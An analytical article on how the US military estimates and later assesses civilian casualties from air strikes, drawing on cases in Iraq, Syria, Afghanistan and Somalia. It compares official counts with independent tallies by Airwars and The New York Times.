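The Level 5 worksheet has lines for civilian places near the target, and its first line covers the target itself if it is dual-use. It has no line for people inside a purely military target, except human shields. If analysts class a family home as purely military, the estimate seems to exclude its occupants unless they know or suspect the occupants are human shields. This is an inference from the worksheet, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not state it as a rule.

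Other parts of the instruction limit the problem. A house that fighters use while a family still lives there should count as dual-use, which would bring the family into the estimate. Planners can also add people they know about, as they seem to have done with the guard at Hawija, even though the board classed that factory as single-use. The gap matters most when planners don't know the family is there.

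The strike in Mosul al-Jadida, a district in west Mosul, shows how much can depend on that. On 17 March 2017, Iraqi troops under fire asked for help against two Islamic State snipers in a house. An American aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuse. Planners expected it to kill the snipers and damage the front of the upper floor, at most about a fifth of the building.

Instead, the house collapsed on the families sheltering in its lower floors. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led Central Command's investigation, reported in May 2017 that the strike had killed 101 civilians in the house and four next door. Another 36 people whom residents had reported missing were still unaccounted for. Isler found that neither the Americans nor the Iraqi troops had known about the families, and that bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft from watching the area for the two days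 before the strike.

Isler blamed the collapse on explosives that Islamic State fighters had put in the house, with more than four times the explosive weight of the American bomb. Some residents disputed this. In either case, planners made the decision without counting the families inside. Their forecast also left out a secondary explosion if Isler was right, or underestimated what the bomb would do to the building if the residents were.

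If they had known that about 100 civilians were in the house, the estimate under the 2015 rules would have been about 100. Under those rules, analysts use the actual number of occupants if they have it, and they apply a casualty factor of 1.0 to the part of a dual-use building that lies within the Level 3 radius, which here was the whole house. A commander would then have had to weigh 100 civilians against two snipers, and could have looked for another way to help the Iraqi troops.

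### Mistaken identity

In a footnote to the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They base this on feedback from operations and give no figures. The claim can cover only incidents the military knew about, and it refers to incidents rather than deaths. Even so, the Joint Chiefs thought the most common cause of these incidents was an error that their formula doesn't account for.

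CDE analysts start by answering yes or no to whether the target has been positively identified. If the answer is yes, they do the rest of the calculation as though the identification were certain. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the question to clarify that identifying the target is not mainly the analyst's job. The analyst only confirms that someone has done it.

A simple formula shows what this leaves out. Let *C* be the casualty estimate for people near the target, *q* the chance that the identification is wrong, and *M* the number of people at the target itself whom the strike would hurt. If everyone at a wrongly identified target is a civilian, then:

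*expected civilian casualties* = *C* + *qM*

Suppose ten people are in the target building, nobody else is nearby, and the identification has a 10% chance of being wrong. The official estimate of civilian casualties is zero, but the expected number is one. American rules have required "reasonable certainty" without giving it a percentage, so analysts have no agreed figure for the chance of error. A mistaken identification also removes the strike's military advantage, so the commander has misjudged both sides of the proportionality test.

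American forces made such a mistake in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and commanders feared another attack. Their forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed it was carrying a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded held water.

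Commanders waited until the car had stopped in a courtyard, where they expected little risk to civilians. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Video had shown a child in the area two minutes before launch, although he said viewers could easily have missed it. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, and that the teams check specifically for children.

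A better casualty formula would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was an attacker. That belief probably also made the children harder to notice, because people who expect to see a bomber and his accomplices may interpret what they see to fit that expectation. The errors in *q* and *C* can therefore have the same cause, and the true risk is highest when analysts are wrongly confident about both.

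### Out-of-date information

Even a correct identification can become outdated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition already had the 90-day limit on imagery, but extended it to 180 days without requiring a commander's waiver if there were no signs of change. The 2015 edition is stricter, but analysts who lack newer imagery can still produce an estimate if they tell the commander about the added risk.

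The age of a satellite image is a poor guide to who is in a building. A new family can move in without changing anything a satellite can see, and visible changes will probably be missed if nobody has looked recently.

The Dutch found a clear example when they investigated their 22 March 2016 air strike at the University of Mosul. American intelligence had identified a building there as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. The Americans had last updated that intelligence, and estimated the collateral damage, seven weeks before the strike, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*. By the time of the strike, the Islamic State members seem to have left. Two civilian families were moving out to escape bombing nearby, and the strike killed seven people: two men, four women and a child.

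Seven weeks was within the coalition's still-classified limit on the time between an intelligence update and a strike, and well within the 90-day rule for imagery. The planners may therefore have broken no rule about the age of their information.

A fixed limit makes little sense without some idea of how quickly a place changes. Suppose the occupants of a building near a front line have a 3% chance of changing each day. The chance of at least one change after *d* days is 1 − 0.97^*d*, which is about 19% after a week, 78% after seven weeks and 94% after 90 days. In a quiet town where the daily chance is 0.1%, the figure after 90 days is about 9%, so the same limit would be reasonable there but dangerous near the front.

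The investigators recommended that the Dutch military consider the time since the last intelligence update when it plans future missions, and that it pay attention to the risks of relying on coalition partners for intelligence. Just Security argues that the use of a building in a war zone can change from hour to hour. Old maps are also a suspected cause of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Out-of-date information can make an estimate too high if people have left, but a new check protects civilians whether the estimate was too high or too low. The commander may also learn from the check that the enemy has gone.

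### Delayed harm

A strike can also hurt people weeks or years later. If it cuts the power, water pumps may stop and families may have to drink unsafe water. If it damages a hospital, patients may die of conditions that doctors could have treated.

Research by PAX and its partners reports that damage to the electricity network in Hawija reduced access to clean water. At least 108 of the 119 victims they interviewed had lost their livelihoods, according to PAX. When Airwars and PAX published an earlier report in 2020, the mayor said that less than 40% of the damaged buildings had been rebuilt, and the industrial area was still short of water and electricity.

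The American method captures little of this beyond its checks for flooding, fire and toxic releases. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike that would damage a civilian power line is rated "5 Low" if nothing else is at risk. Damage to the line adds no casualties to the estimate, even if the line supplies a hospital. For cyber operations, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for extensive intelligence to identify "second and higher order effects".

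Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American advocacy group, told The Intercept that the United States and its partners had failed to address harm including disease, hunger and displacement. The Netherlands has signed an international declaration on explosive weapons that commits it to take account of direct and indirect effects on civilians. If planners know that a transformer powers a hospital, deaths from an outage may be easier to foresee than the presence of a pedestrian.

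The case against including delayed harm is that it depends on many later events, such as how quickly engineers make repairs and whether aid arrives. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that attackers generally need not consider remote harms, but should consider deaths they expect soon after an attack because a connected hospital has lost power. The Dutch defence ministry took a narrower view after the Mosul University strike. Two people were burned trying to rescue relatives from the building, but the ministry declined to respond to their injuries, saying that it could not verify them independently and that they were "not a direct result of the use of weapons".

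Uncertainty is a good reason to keep delayed deaths out of a single casualty figure, because a guess about disease over the next year could outweigh a fairly sound estimate of casualties in the house next to the target. Planners have less reason to ignore those deaths altogether, because they could give the commander a separate assessment of which pumps, power lines and hospitals a strike would disable, how many people depend on them and how long repairs would probably take.

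## How the military decides whether a strike harmed civilians

To find out how much their estimates leave out, commanders need to know whom each strike hurt. For this they depend on civilian harm assessments, which staff usually carry out far from the site. A death enters the official count only if someone reports it and staff match the report to an American strike. Staff must then accept that the strike hurt people and that those people were civilians.

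Real cases can drop out at each of these four steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose each step keeps 80% of the real cases that reach it. The recording probability, which is the chance that harm which really happened enters the official record, is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A procedure that kept four out of five real cases at every step would still miss more than half of them.

### The procedure and the 2023 changes

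American forces adopted short assessments in about 2014, when reports of civilian casualties from the war against the Islamic State began to arrive too fast for full investigations. Researchers from RAND and CNA, two American research organisations, found in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022) that the assessment process varied between regional commands, and that the commands for Europe and the Pacific had no final procedure.

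The Pentagon set common rules for every command in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (DoDI 3000.17, 2023). The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, describes the same rules in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, published in 2026. The instruction is still in force, but the Department of War Inspector General (2026) warned that the department may not comply with it, because commands have lost or reassigned many of the staff and have stopped paying for the shared database.

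Under these rules, reports go to a civilian harm assessment cell, a group of specialists who work for the command. Military units must tell the cell about any sign of civilian casualties. The cell also collects reports from journalists, monitoring groups, social media and the public. It needs the date, time and specific location, and some indication that people were hurt and that American forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should ask the source for more information where practicable.

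In an initial review, staff then search operational records for a strike that could have caused the harm. If they find none, they may recommend closing the case. If they find one, they go on to assess whether it is "more likely than not" that the strike hurt or killed civilians, and estimate how many. A commander or delegate approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.

Under DoDI 3000.17, which tightened the process, people directly involved in a strike may no longer review it. Staff can accept a report without imagery, and if they cannot settle on a number of casualties, they should give a range or its upper end. They must reopen a case when new information could change the result. The rules also cover secret operations.

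Under the instruction, officials should also stop calling reports "credible" or "non-credible" in public and instead say whether it is more likely than not that civilians were harmed. The label "non-credible" seemed to cast doubt on the witnesses, even when staff had only failed to find a matching strike.

### The Civilian Casualty Files

The fullest evidence of how assessments work in practice predates these changes. Azmat Khan, a journalist at The New York Times, began requesting assessments under freedom-of-information law in March 2017, and the newspaper later sued the Defense Department and Central Command for them. It obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments the military had produced of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. They ran to more than 5,400 pages. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed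 the files together, which military officials admitted they had not done. The newspaper published the documents as the Civilian Casualty Files.

Reviewers had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports, or about one in six. To check their work, Times reporters visited the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. They also visited dozens of sites in Afghanistan, for which they had no files. In 35 of the accepted cases, the reporters found the exact point of impact and people who had survived or seen the strike. They checked the casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

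Neither the released files nor the visited sites are a random sample, so Khan's percentages may not hold for the whole air war. The files are still strong evidence of how reviewers reasoned, because the reviewers wrote them for internal use.

### Matching a report to a strike

Most of the reports that the military rejected never reached video review. Khan found that reviewers had closed about a quarter of them for lack of detail, such as a specific location or a 48-hour period in which the strike had happened. They had rejected more than half because they found either no matching strike in the area or too many possible matches to identify the right one.

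Staff can reasonably reject a report that matches no strike if the logs are complete and they have searched the right place. In Iraq and Syria, they often could not count on either. Military personnel told RAND and CNA that units sometimes typed their strikes into a log by hand, and that some reviewers could not access the classified network that held the official combat assessments. After the military replaced its system for storing strike video, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. Another staff member knew that data were missing but could not say how much.

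Khan tested the logs using videos that the coalition had posted online of some of its strikes. She worked out where those strikes had happened and asked the military whether it had struck those places, and sometimes it told her it had not. She explained this method in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*.

Reviewers also made mistakes in locating reported deaths. They gave up on a report of about 30 deaths in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul, because they could not find it on a map. Khan's team found it on Google Maps as "Sihah". In another case, reviewers searched for "Al-Bab" and "Al-Gharbi" separately, although the report concerned a single place, Al-Bab Al-Gharbi.

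In January 2017 an officer received reports of a strike on a funeral in the al-Shifaa neighbourhood of Mosul. He searched the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. But Muslims bury the dead quickly and rarely hold funerals at cemeteries. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's family home, and a video that accompanied the first reports showed the entrance to a house. Khan found that the strike had killed 11 people.

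Staff must now search a suitably wide area and period, and contact the source when a location is unclear. These rules could prevent some of these mistakes, but they would not help with a strike that nobody had logged.

### What reviewers can learn from video

When reviewers did find a matching strike, they usually relied on aerial video. On 6 January 2017, American aircraft bombed what planners believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters in Zerai, another neighbourhood of Mosul. Planners expected no civilian casualties. The video taken after the strike lasted 1 minute 22 seconds and showed no dead or injured civilians, so reviewers rejected reports of civilian casualties. But the bombs had hit three family homes and killed 16 civilians, while a nearby house that fighters did use was untouched. The Islamic State had posted footage of the rescue. The military acknowledged the deaths in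 September 2020, after the Times had pursued the case for years.

Video can miss casualties because smoke covers the site or bodies lie under collapsed roofs. Rescuers often wait because they fear a second strike, and the recording may end before they arrive. In some cases there was no recording, and reviewers treated that as a reason to reject the allegation. One analyst who recorded strikes told Khan that superiors often had the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target. The analyst spoke anonymously, and Khan gives no second source for the claim.

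How much should a video without visible casualties count against a report? RAND and CNA cite research on 21 incidents in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties. Analysts who had assessed the damage from video had missed the casualties in 19 of them, or about 90%. Now suppose that a witness's account and a matching strike make it 60% likely that civilians were hurt. If video misses casualties as often as it did in Afghanistan, and never shows any when there are none, the probability after a video with no visible casualties is:

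(0.6 × 0.905) / (0.6 × 0.905 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.58

The report would still pass the "more likely than not" test. But the Afghan sample is small, and ground teams may have gone to places where the video was especially poor. If video missed casualties only half the time, the probability that the same report is true would drop to 43%, and it would fail the test. Reviewers therefore need to know how often their video misses people, a rate that will differ between a man on an open road and a family in a basement.

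According to RAND and CNA, reviewers often rejected reports of civilian casualties from strikes on buildings when the military's own material neither confirmed nor ruled them out. Pentagon officials told the researchers that they took "more likely than not" to mean a probability of 51%. The researchers concluded that reviewers applied a higher standard in practice, because they often wanted positive proof from a military source, and that this led to systematic undercounting in some cases.

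On 20 March 2017, American forces bombed a school in Raqqa province, Syria, because they believed 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. The military had no images of civilian casualties and rejected the first reports. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including relatives of the victims, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military reversed its decision after Human Rights Watch shared its findings.

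Under DoDI 3000.17, staff should accept a report of civilian harm if they have reason to believe it, unless other information gives them greater reason to believe that the strike did not hurt civilians. A short video of a collapsed roof would rarely be enough to reject a report.

### Interviews and site visits

Among the 1,311 assessments, Khan found one in which the military had visited the site and two in which it had interviewed survivors or witnesses. Site visits were more common, but still unusual, in full investigations, which are longer and more formal. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, examined 228 investigation reports. Investigators had inspected the site in only 16% of the cases, according to The Intercept (2020). Few assessments led to a full investigation; reviewers recommended one in fewer than 12%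 of the cases they accepted.

Reviewers who do not speak to witnesses cannot clear up small inconsistencies. In April 2015, bombs hit an electricity substation in East Mosul, and Airwars passed on reports that dozens of rescuers had died. One witness correctly said that there were three bombs, but he also said that the third fell 15 minutes after the second and did not explode, which did not match the military's records. Reviewers rejected the report because of "discrepancies in eyewitness accounts". They accepted it later, after the Times visited the site and told them that at least 18 civilians had died.

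A lack of interviews also lowers the count in cases that reviewers accept. About 37% of the accepted reports came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or other organisations, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the other accepted cases that Khan checked, she found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. In June 2016, a strike near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. The military recorded two injured, both of whom had been visible on video before the strike. The dead it missed included a man at a fruit stall under a tarpaulin and another under the awning of an ice-cream shop.

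Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that investigators may be unable to reach a site or interview people in hostile territory. The Department of War gives a similar reason for holding no interviews or site visits after three strikes in Yemen in 2025, but it still concluded from intelligence, imagery and published reports that the strikes had harmed civilians. Reviewers can therefore accept a report of civilian harm without visiting the site. They may also be able to interview witnesses by telephone or through a local organisation, though the accounts would be harder to check.

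### Deciding who was a civilian

DoDI 3000.17 defines a civilian casualty as the death or injury of civilians "who are protected as such", which excludes civilians who were taking part in hostilities. Reviewers can agree that a strike killed four people and record no civilian deaths if they judge that all four were taking part in hostilities.

The Intercept obtained an internal file in which US Africa Command assessed whether an American air strike in Somalia had harmed civilians. The strike, on 2 August 2018, hit a vehicle with four men in it. The command announced that it had killed four "terrorists". In the file, staff assessed only two of the men as armed and linked three to the armed group al-Shabaab through "circumstantial factors", which they did not explain. Amnesty International interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the dead were civilians: a businessman and two well-diggers.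 The command rejected that conclusion.

Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations forces in Africa until 2017, told The Intercept that they could target any man of military age whom they saw with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area that supported the group. Africa Command disputed this but would not explain its standards. Anonymous officials made a similar claim to the Times about a 2019 strike at Baghuz, in Syria, according to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*. They said the Pentagon's review had counted every adult male there as a fighter, armed or not. Although these accounts do not establish a general rule, they suggest that some reviewers presumed men to be fighters when their status was unclear, whereas the law requires presuming them to be civilians.

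Africa Command has twice revised its findings about another strike, near El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018. It first announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it acknowledged that a woman and a child were among the dead. In 2025, after civil society groups sent new information, staff re-examined the footage with new methods, held more interviews and added a teenage boy to the civilian dead. The case shows that reopening an assessment can correct the count, although the boy's death went uncounted for seven years.

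The definition of a civilian can also determine the result for a whole campaign. The Department of War recorded no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, where it began striking people it calls "narco-terrorists". The same passage refers readers to further information on who counts as a civilian or a combatant. If the people struck were civilians, the figure of zero is wrong, even if the Pentagon counted every death.

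### Confirmation bias at Tokhar and Wadi Hajar

Khan found confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information to fit an existing belief, throughout the files. Analysts mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and took men riding motorcycles together to be preparing an attack. Khan told GIJN that in the first assessment she read, military personnel had described people opening gates as an "ISIS tactic". They had also noted that no women or children were visible, although they had filmed during the hottest hours of the day, when families were likely to be indoors.

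The deadliest example is the bombing at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016 an American special operations task force was supporting local troops about two kilometres away. It saw people travel in pickup trucks to three sites it believed were Islamic State "staging areas" and concluded that fighters were gathering for a counterattack. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 19 July it bombed the three sites and five vehicles, and reported killing 85 fighters.

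Reports of many civilian deaths appeared online almost at once. Unusually, the task force carried out a full investigation. It found that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died, and that nobody had been negligent.

Khan visited Tokhar in December 2018. Survivors told her that about 200 villagers had walked to the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to sleep in four houses away from the fighting. They had seen drones overhead for weeks and took comfort in thinking the coalition knew they were there. She documented the names of the dead house by house, checked them with local journalists and other sources, and concluded that more than 120 civilians had died. The survivors said there had been no sign of the Islamic State near the houses.

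If Khan is right, most or all of the 85 "fighters" were villagers. Better logs or longer video of the aftermath would not have changed the investigators' count much, because they had already accepted that the strike hit the right place and killed many people. They still held the assumption behind the strike, that a crowd moving at night near a front line must be a military force, and they interpreted the civilian deaths to fit it.

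Reviewers did find the mistake at Wadi Hajar, a neighbourhood of West Mosul. In February 2017, American forces were looking for a car bomb, which intelligence described as a dark, heavily armoured vehicle. An air-support coordinator saw a green car whose windows seemed to be covered. He saw no armour, but he identified both it and a white car behind it as car bombs. The cars drove away from the front line and stopped at a junction where people were standing on a covered pavement. The driver of the first car got out and joined them, and an officer approved the strike.

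Reviewers later found no evidence of a bomb. The car had no heavy armour, and there was no secondary explosion. The people on the pavement were visible in the footage, but the team did not mention them in its messages before the strike. The reviewers accepted that five people near the car had been killed or injured.

The car was in fact a blue Opel estate. Majid Mahmoud Ahmed was driving his wife and two children out of the neighbourhood on the Islamic State's orders, with his brother's family in the white car behind. He had stopped to greet a friend. Khan found that the strike had killed seven people, including all four members of Ahmed's family, and badly injured others. The reviewers had corrected the identification without learning who the victims were or how many had died.

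Commands often reviewed strikes they had approved, and in many cases the unit that carried out the attack did the review. One special operations unit rejected a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had found no evidence of civilian casualties. DoDI 3000.17 now requires someone else to do the review, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But independent reviewers will usually start from the same target folder, and may come to share the beliefs of the people who wrote it.

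### Errors in recorded causes

Assessments should record why civilians were harmed as well as how many, because planners can correct only the mistakes they know about. Khan compared the causes given in the military's files with those she found at the sites.

| Cause | In the military's files | At the sites that the Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification of civilians as fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents and nearly a third of casualties |
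| Failure to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases, and slightly less of casualties | 37% of accepted cases and nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| People entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of accepted cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure given |

A single strike can have several causes, so the figures overlap. The two columns also cover different groups of strikes, and the visited sites include some where the military had rejected the report. The gap between 4% and 17% therefore does not measure how often reviewers recorded the wrong cause.

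Even so, misidentification is the cause reviewers are most likely to miss. If they still believe the victims were fighters, they will record no civilian casualties, and the case will not appear in the statistics on causes. Suppose 100 strikes harmed civilians, 30 of them through misidentification. If reviewers recognise 10% of those 30 and 60% of the other 70, they will record 3 misidentification cases and 42 others. Misidentification will then make up about 7% of the recorded cases, although it caused 30% of the harmful strikes.

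Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, made a similar argument in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He and a colleague cited research in which misidentification was one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations. They expected the military to undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground. The Joint Chiefs had written in 2015 that misidentification caused most collateral damage incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% figure. The difference may exist partly because soldiers in earlier wars could more often go and see who had died.

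In the cases the military has accepted, the most common cause of civilian harm is someone walking into view after a crew has fired. This is easy to see on video and usually hurts only one or two people. RAND and CNA found that military sources are good at detecting small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but poor at detecting harm from strikes on buildings, which tend to hurt many more people. The files therefore overrepresent the accidents that cameras record best. A command that trusted them might buy wider camera coverage before improving its checks on who the targets were.

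The forms made such errors hard to discover. They had no boxes for specific causes, and the few spaces for causes or lessons were mostly empty or blacked out. Lewis told Khan that he had tried to analyse the assessments together, but that almost all of this work was cut from the 2018 study. Under DoDI 3000.17, one purpose of an assessment is now to identify and document causes. Yet the minimum data that commands must keep on each case has no separate entry for the cause, although it includes the location, the weapon, the number of casualties and any lessons.

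### The Pentagon's replies

Captain Urban told Khan that the military does the best it can in the circumstances, and that its counts do not always match those of outside groups. He acknowledged that "confirmation bias is a real concern". He also said that Islamic State fighters had based themselves among civilians and used them as human shields, and that staff facing an urgent threat have little time to decide.

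In its 2026 report, the Department of War argues that information from journalists and other organisations can be valuable but may be "incomplete or inaccurate" on its own. Its staff combine that information with planning data and intelligence that outsiders do not have. They must also watch for deliberate disinformation.

These points are reasonable, and a higher outside figure is not necessarily the right one. When several air forces are bombing an area, outsiders may not be able to tell whose bomb hit a house. Witnesses may not know that a neighbour was a fighter, or may be afraid to say so. Khan left the wives and children of Islamic State fighters out of her comparison of death tolls because she could not easily verify information about them.

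The military's flight records can show whether an American aircraft struck a building, but not who was inside. The intelligence that led planners to expect only fighters is also a poor check on whether they were right. At Zerai, at the substation in East Mosul and at the school near Raqqa, the military had its own intelligence from the start and changed its conclusion only after outsiders had spoken to people there.

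The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) forbids Pentagon staff to publicly cite as authoritative any casualty figures from groups the United States has designated as terrorist, government bodies those groups control, or sources that rely on either. The stated reason is that such groups inflate or hide deaths for their own benefit. The ban covers public statements, so reviewers can apparently still use the figures as leads.

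Under the same memorandum, staff who lack credible information should not estimate casualties publicly and should say instead that they cannot provide an assessment. Under DoDI 3000.17, commands should publish a range or an upper figure when they accept that civilians were hurt but cannot settle on a number. A command can follow both documents if it has enough information for a range. If commands apply the memorandum more broadly, some strikes that hurt civilians will have no public figure, and totals of the published figures will in effect count those strikes as zero.

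## How far official counts fall short of independent ones

The American-led coalition has accepted that it killed 1,475 civilians in its war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars puts the total between 8,264 and 13,360 in its public database, *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*. It has also counted more deaths in Somalia and Yemen than the military has. The gap varies widely, and part of it comes from differences in what the two sides count.

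### How Airwars builds a record

Airwars' *Casualty Recording* explains that the group's researchers search local-language news and social media every day for allegations of civilian casualties and save the posts, photographs and video they find. Other staff summarise each event, locate it as precisely as they can and note whom each source blames. Every file goes through at least three rounds of review, according to the group's *Source library explanatory note*.

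Each Airwars file covers one incident, which the group's *Methodology note* (2023) for the war in Gaza defines as a moment and place at which sources allege that an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Strikes that hurt only fighters do not get a file. Researchers include sources of any political affiliation, without endorsing them.

After a strike near Jilib, Somalia, on 2 February 2020, US Africa Command announced that it had killed one "terrorist" and, by its current assessment, no civilians. Airwars found a tweet by a Somali journalist who wrote that the strike had killed one of his relatives and injured three others. A local radio station identified the dead relative as Nurto Kusow, aged 17. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported that month that the command was reviewing several earlier strikes because of Airwars'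 findings.

Sources often disagree about the number of dead, so each Airwars file has a minimum and a maximum. If a news site reports five deaths and later raises the figure to ten, while a relative lists eight names, Airwars uses the site's latest figure and records a range of 8 to 10. It does not count people missing under rubble until a source says they have died. Airwars assumes that victims were civilians unless a source says otherwise. If sources disagree about whether four dead men were fighters, the minimum number of civilian deaths is zero.

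The low total for a whole campaign is the sum of the minimums for every incident, and the high total is the sum of the maximums. The range between them is not a statistical confidence interval, and neither total includes deaths that nobody reported.

Airwars also grades each incident by the quality of the reporting. In Iraq and Syria the grades break down as follows:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Reported civilian deaths |
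|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The military has accepted responsibility, or two or more sources report the harm and blame a particular force | 1,561 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | Too few sources support the claim of harm or the claim of responsibility | 435 | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 784 | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | Later information suggests that the first reports were wrong | 229 | 693–1,076 |

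Only the first row goes into the headline total. If Airwars had counted every allegation, the total would have been between 19,233 and 29,841.

The grades do not measure the probability that a report is true. Two news sites may repeat the same false rumour and produce a "fair" incident, and a real death stays "weak" if only one neighbour reported it. The grading criteria also vary slightly between wars. In Gaza, a credible incident can be "fair" even if only one source names the force responsible, because local reporters usually take it for granted that the bombs are Israeli.

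### A ground survey in northern Iraq

Airwars can record a death only if someone has reported it. For The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal started with the strikes instead. They chose three areas of Nineveh Province that the Islamic State had recently lost: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of east Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike there during Islamic State rule, 103 in all.

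They went from street to street and checked satellite images from before and after the strikes for damage they had missed. They excluded buildings destroyed in ground fighting or in revenge demolitions. At the strike sites they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, such as weapons or human remains. They also mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived, and checked every reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

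Khan and Gopal still had to work out which strikes were the coalition's, because the Iraqi Air Force had bombed the same areas. Coalition analysts compared the 103 locations with their strike log and classed a site as a "probable" coalition strike if the log had one within 50 metres. Khan and Gopal had reason to try a wider limit as well, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition had published a video of itself bombing the plant.

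| Strikes included | Number of strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

About one strike in five killed civilians, whichever limit they used. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. The rate they found was therefore about 31 times the official one.

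That ratio probably overstates the undercount, because it compares three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, and a bomb is more likely to kill a civilian in a town than in open country. The sample is also small. If the 30 "probable" strikes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 10% to 37%, though even the lower figure is about 15 times the coalition's rate.

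A comparison within the sample avoids the problem of location. In an interview for Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths. The 75 included the 21 at sites within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's own log.

The choice of sites may have made the death toll in the sample unusually low for Iraqi towns. The sample left out west Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in. Gopal told Airwars that a large local tribe had long worked with the Americans, who therefore had better informants there than in some other provinces. He also thought the strikes had killed many children of Islamic State members. Those children are missing from the sample because their families had fled or were in camps.

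### Totals by campaign

Airwars has published totals for several American campaigns. Airwars and Amnesty International jointly put the toll of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, the Islamic State's Syrian capital, at up to 1,600, about ten times the official figure at the time, according to an article on the website of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights. For Yemen, Airwars published one count in October 2020, covering President Trump's first term until then, and another in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

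| Campaign | Date of the figures | Official civilian deaths | Independent count | Independent count divided by official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | November 2026 | 1,475 in 368 incidents | 8,264–13,360 in 1,561 incidents | 5.6–9.1 |
| Raqqa, 2017 (part of the row above) | 2019 | About 160 | Up to 1,600 | Up to about 10 |
| Somalia, from 2007 | February 2020 | 2 in one incident | 71–139 in 31 incidents | 36–70 |
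| Yemen, from January 2017 | October 2020 | No more than 12 | At least 86 | At least 7 |
| Yemen, 2025 | August 2026 | 153 in three incidents | At least 224 in at least 30 incidents | At least 1.5 |

The independent figures include confirmed incidents and those Airwars considers likely. The official figures include only people whom the military classes as civilians and thinks it "more likely than not" killed.

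In Iraq and Syria, most of the gap comes from incidents that the coalition has not accepted at all. Airwars has 4.2 times as many incidents, and its minimum number of deaths per incident is 1.3 times the official average:

8,264 / 1,475 ≈ (1,561 / 368) × (5.3 / 4.0) ≈ 4.2 × 1.3 ≈ 5.6

With Airwars' maximum figures, the second factor rises to 2.1, which is still smaller than the first. The Syrian Observatory article includes a similar comparison for incidents the coalition had accepted by about 2020. The official toll for those incidents was 1,410, while Airwars counted at least 2,024, or 1.4 times as many. Most of the gap would therefore remain even if reviewers had counted the dead perfectly in every case they accepted.

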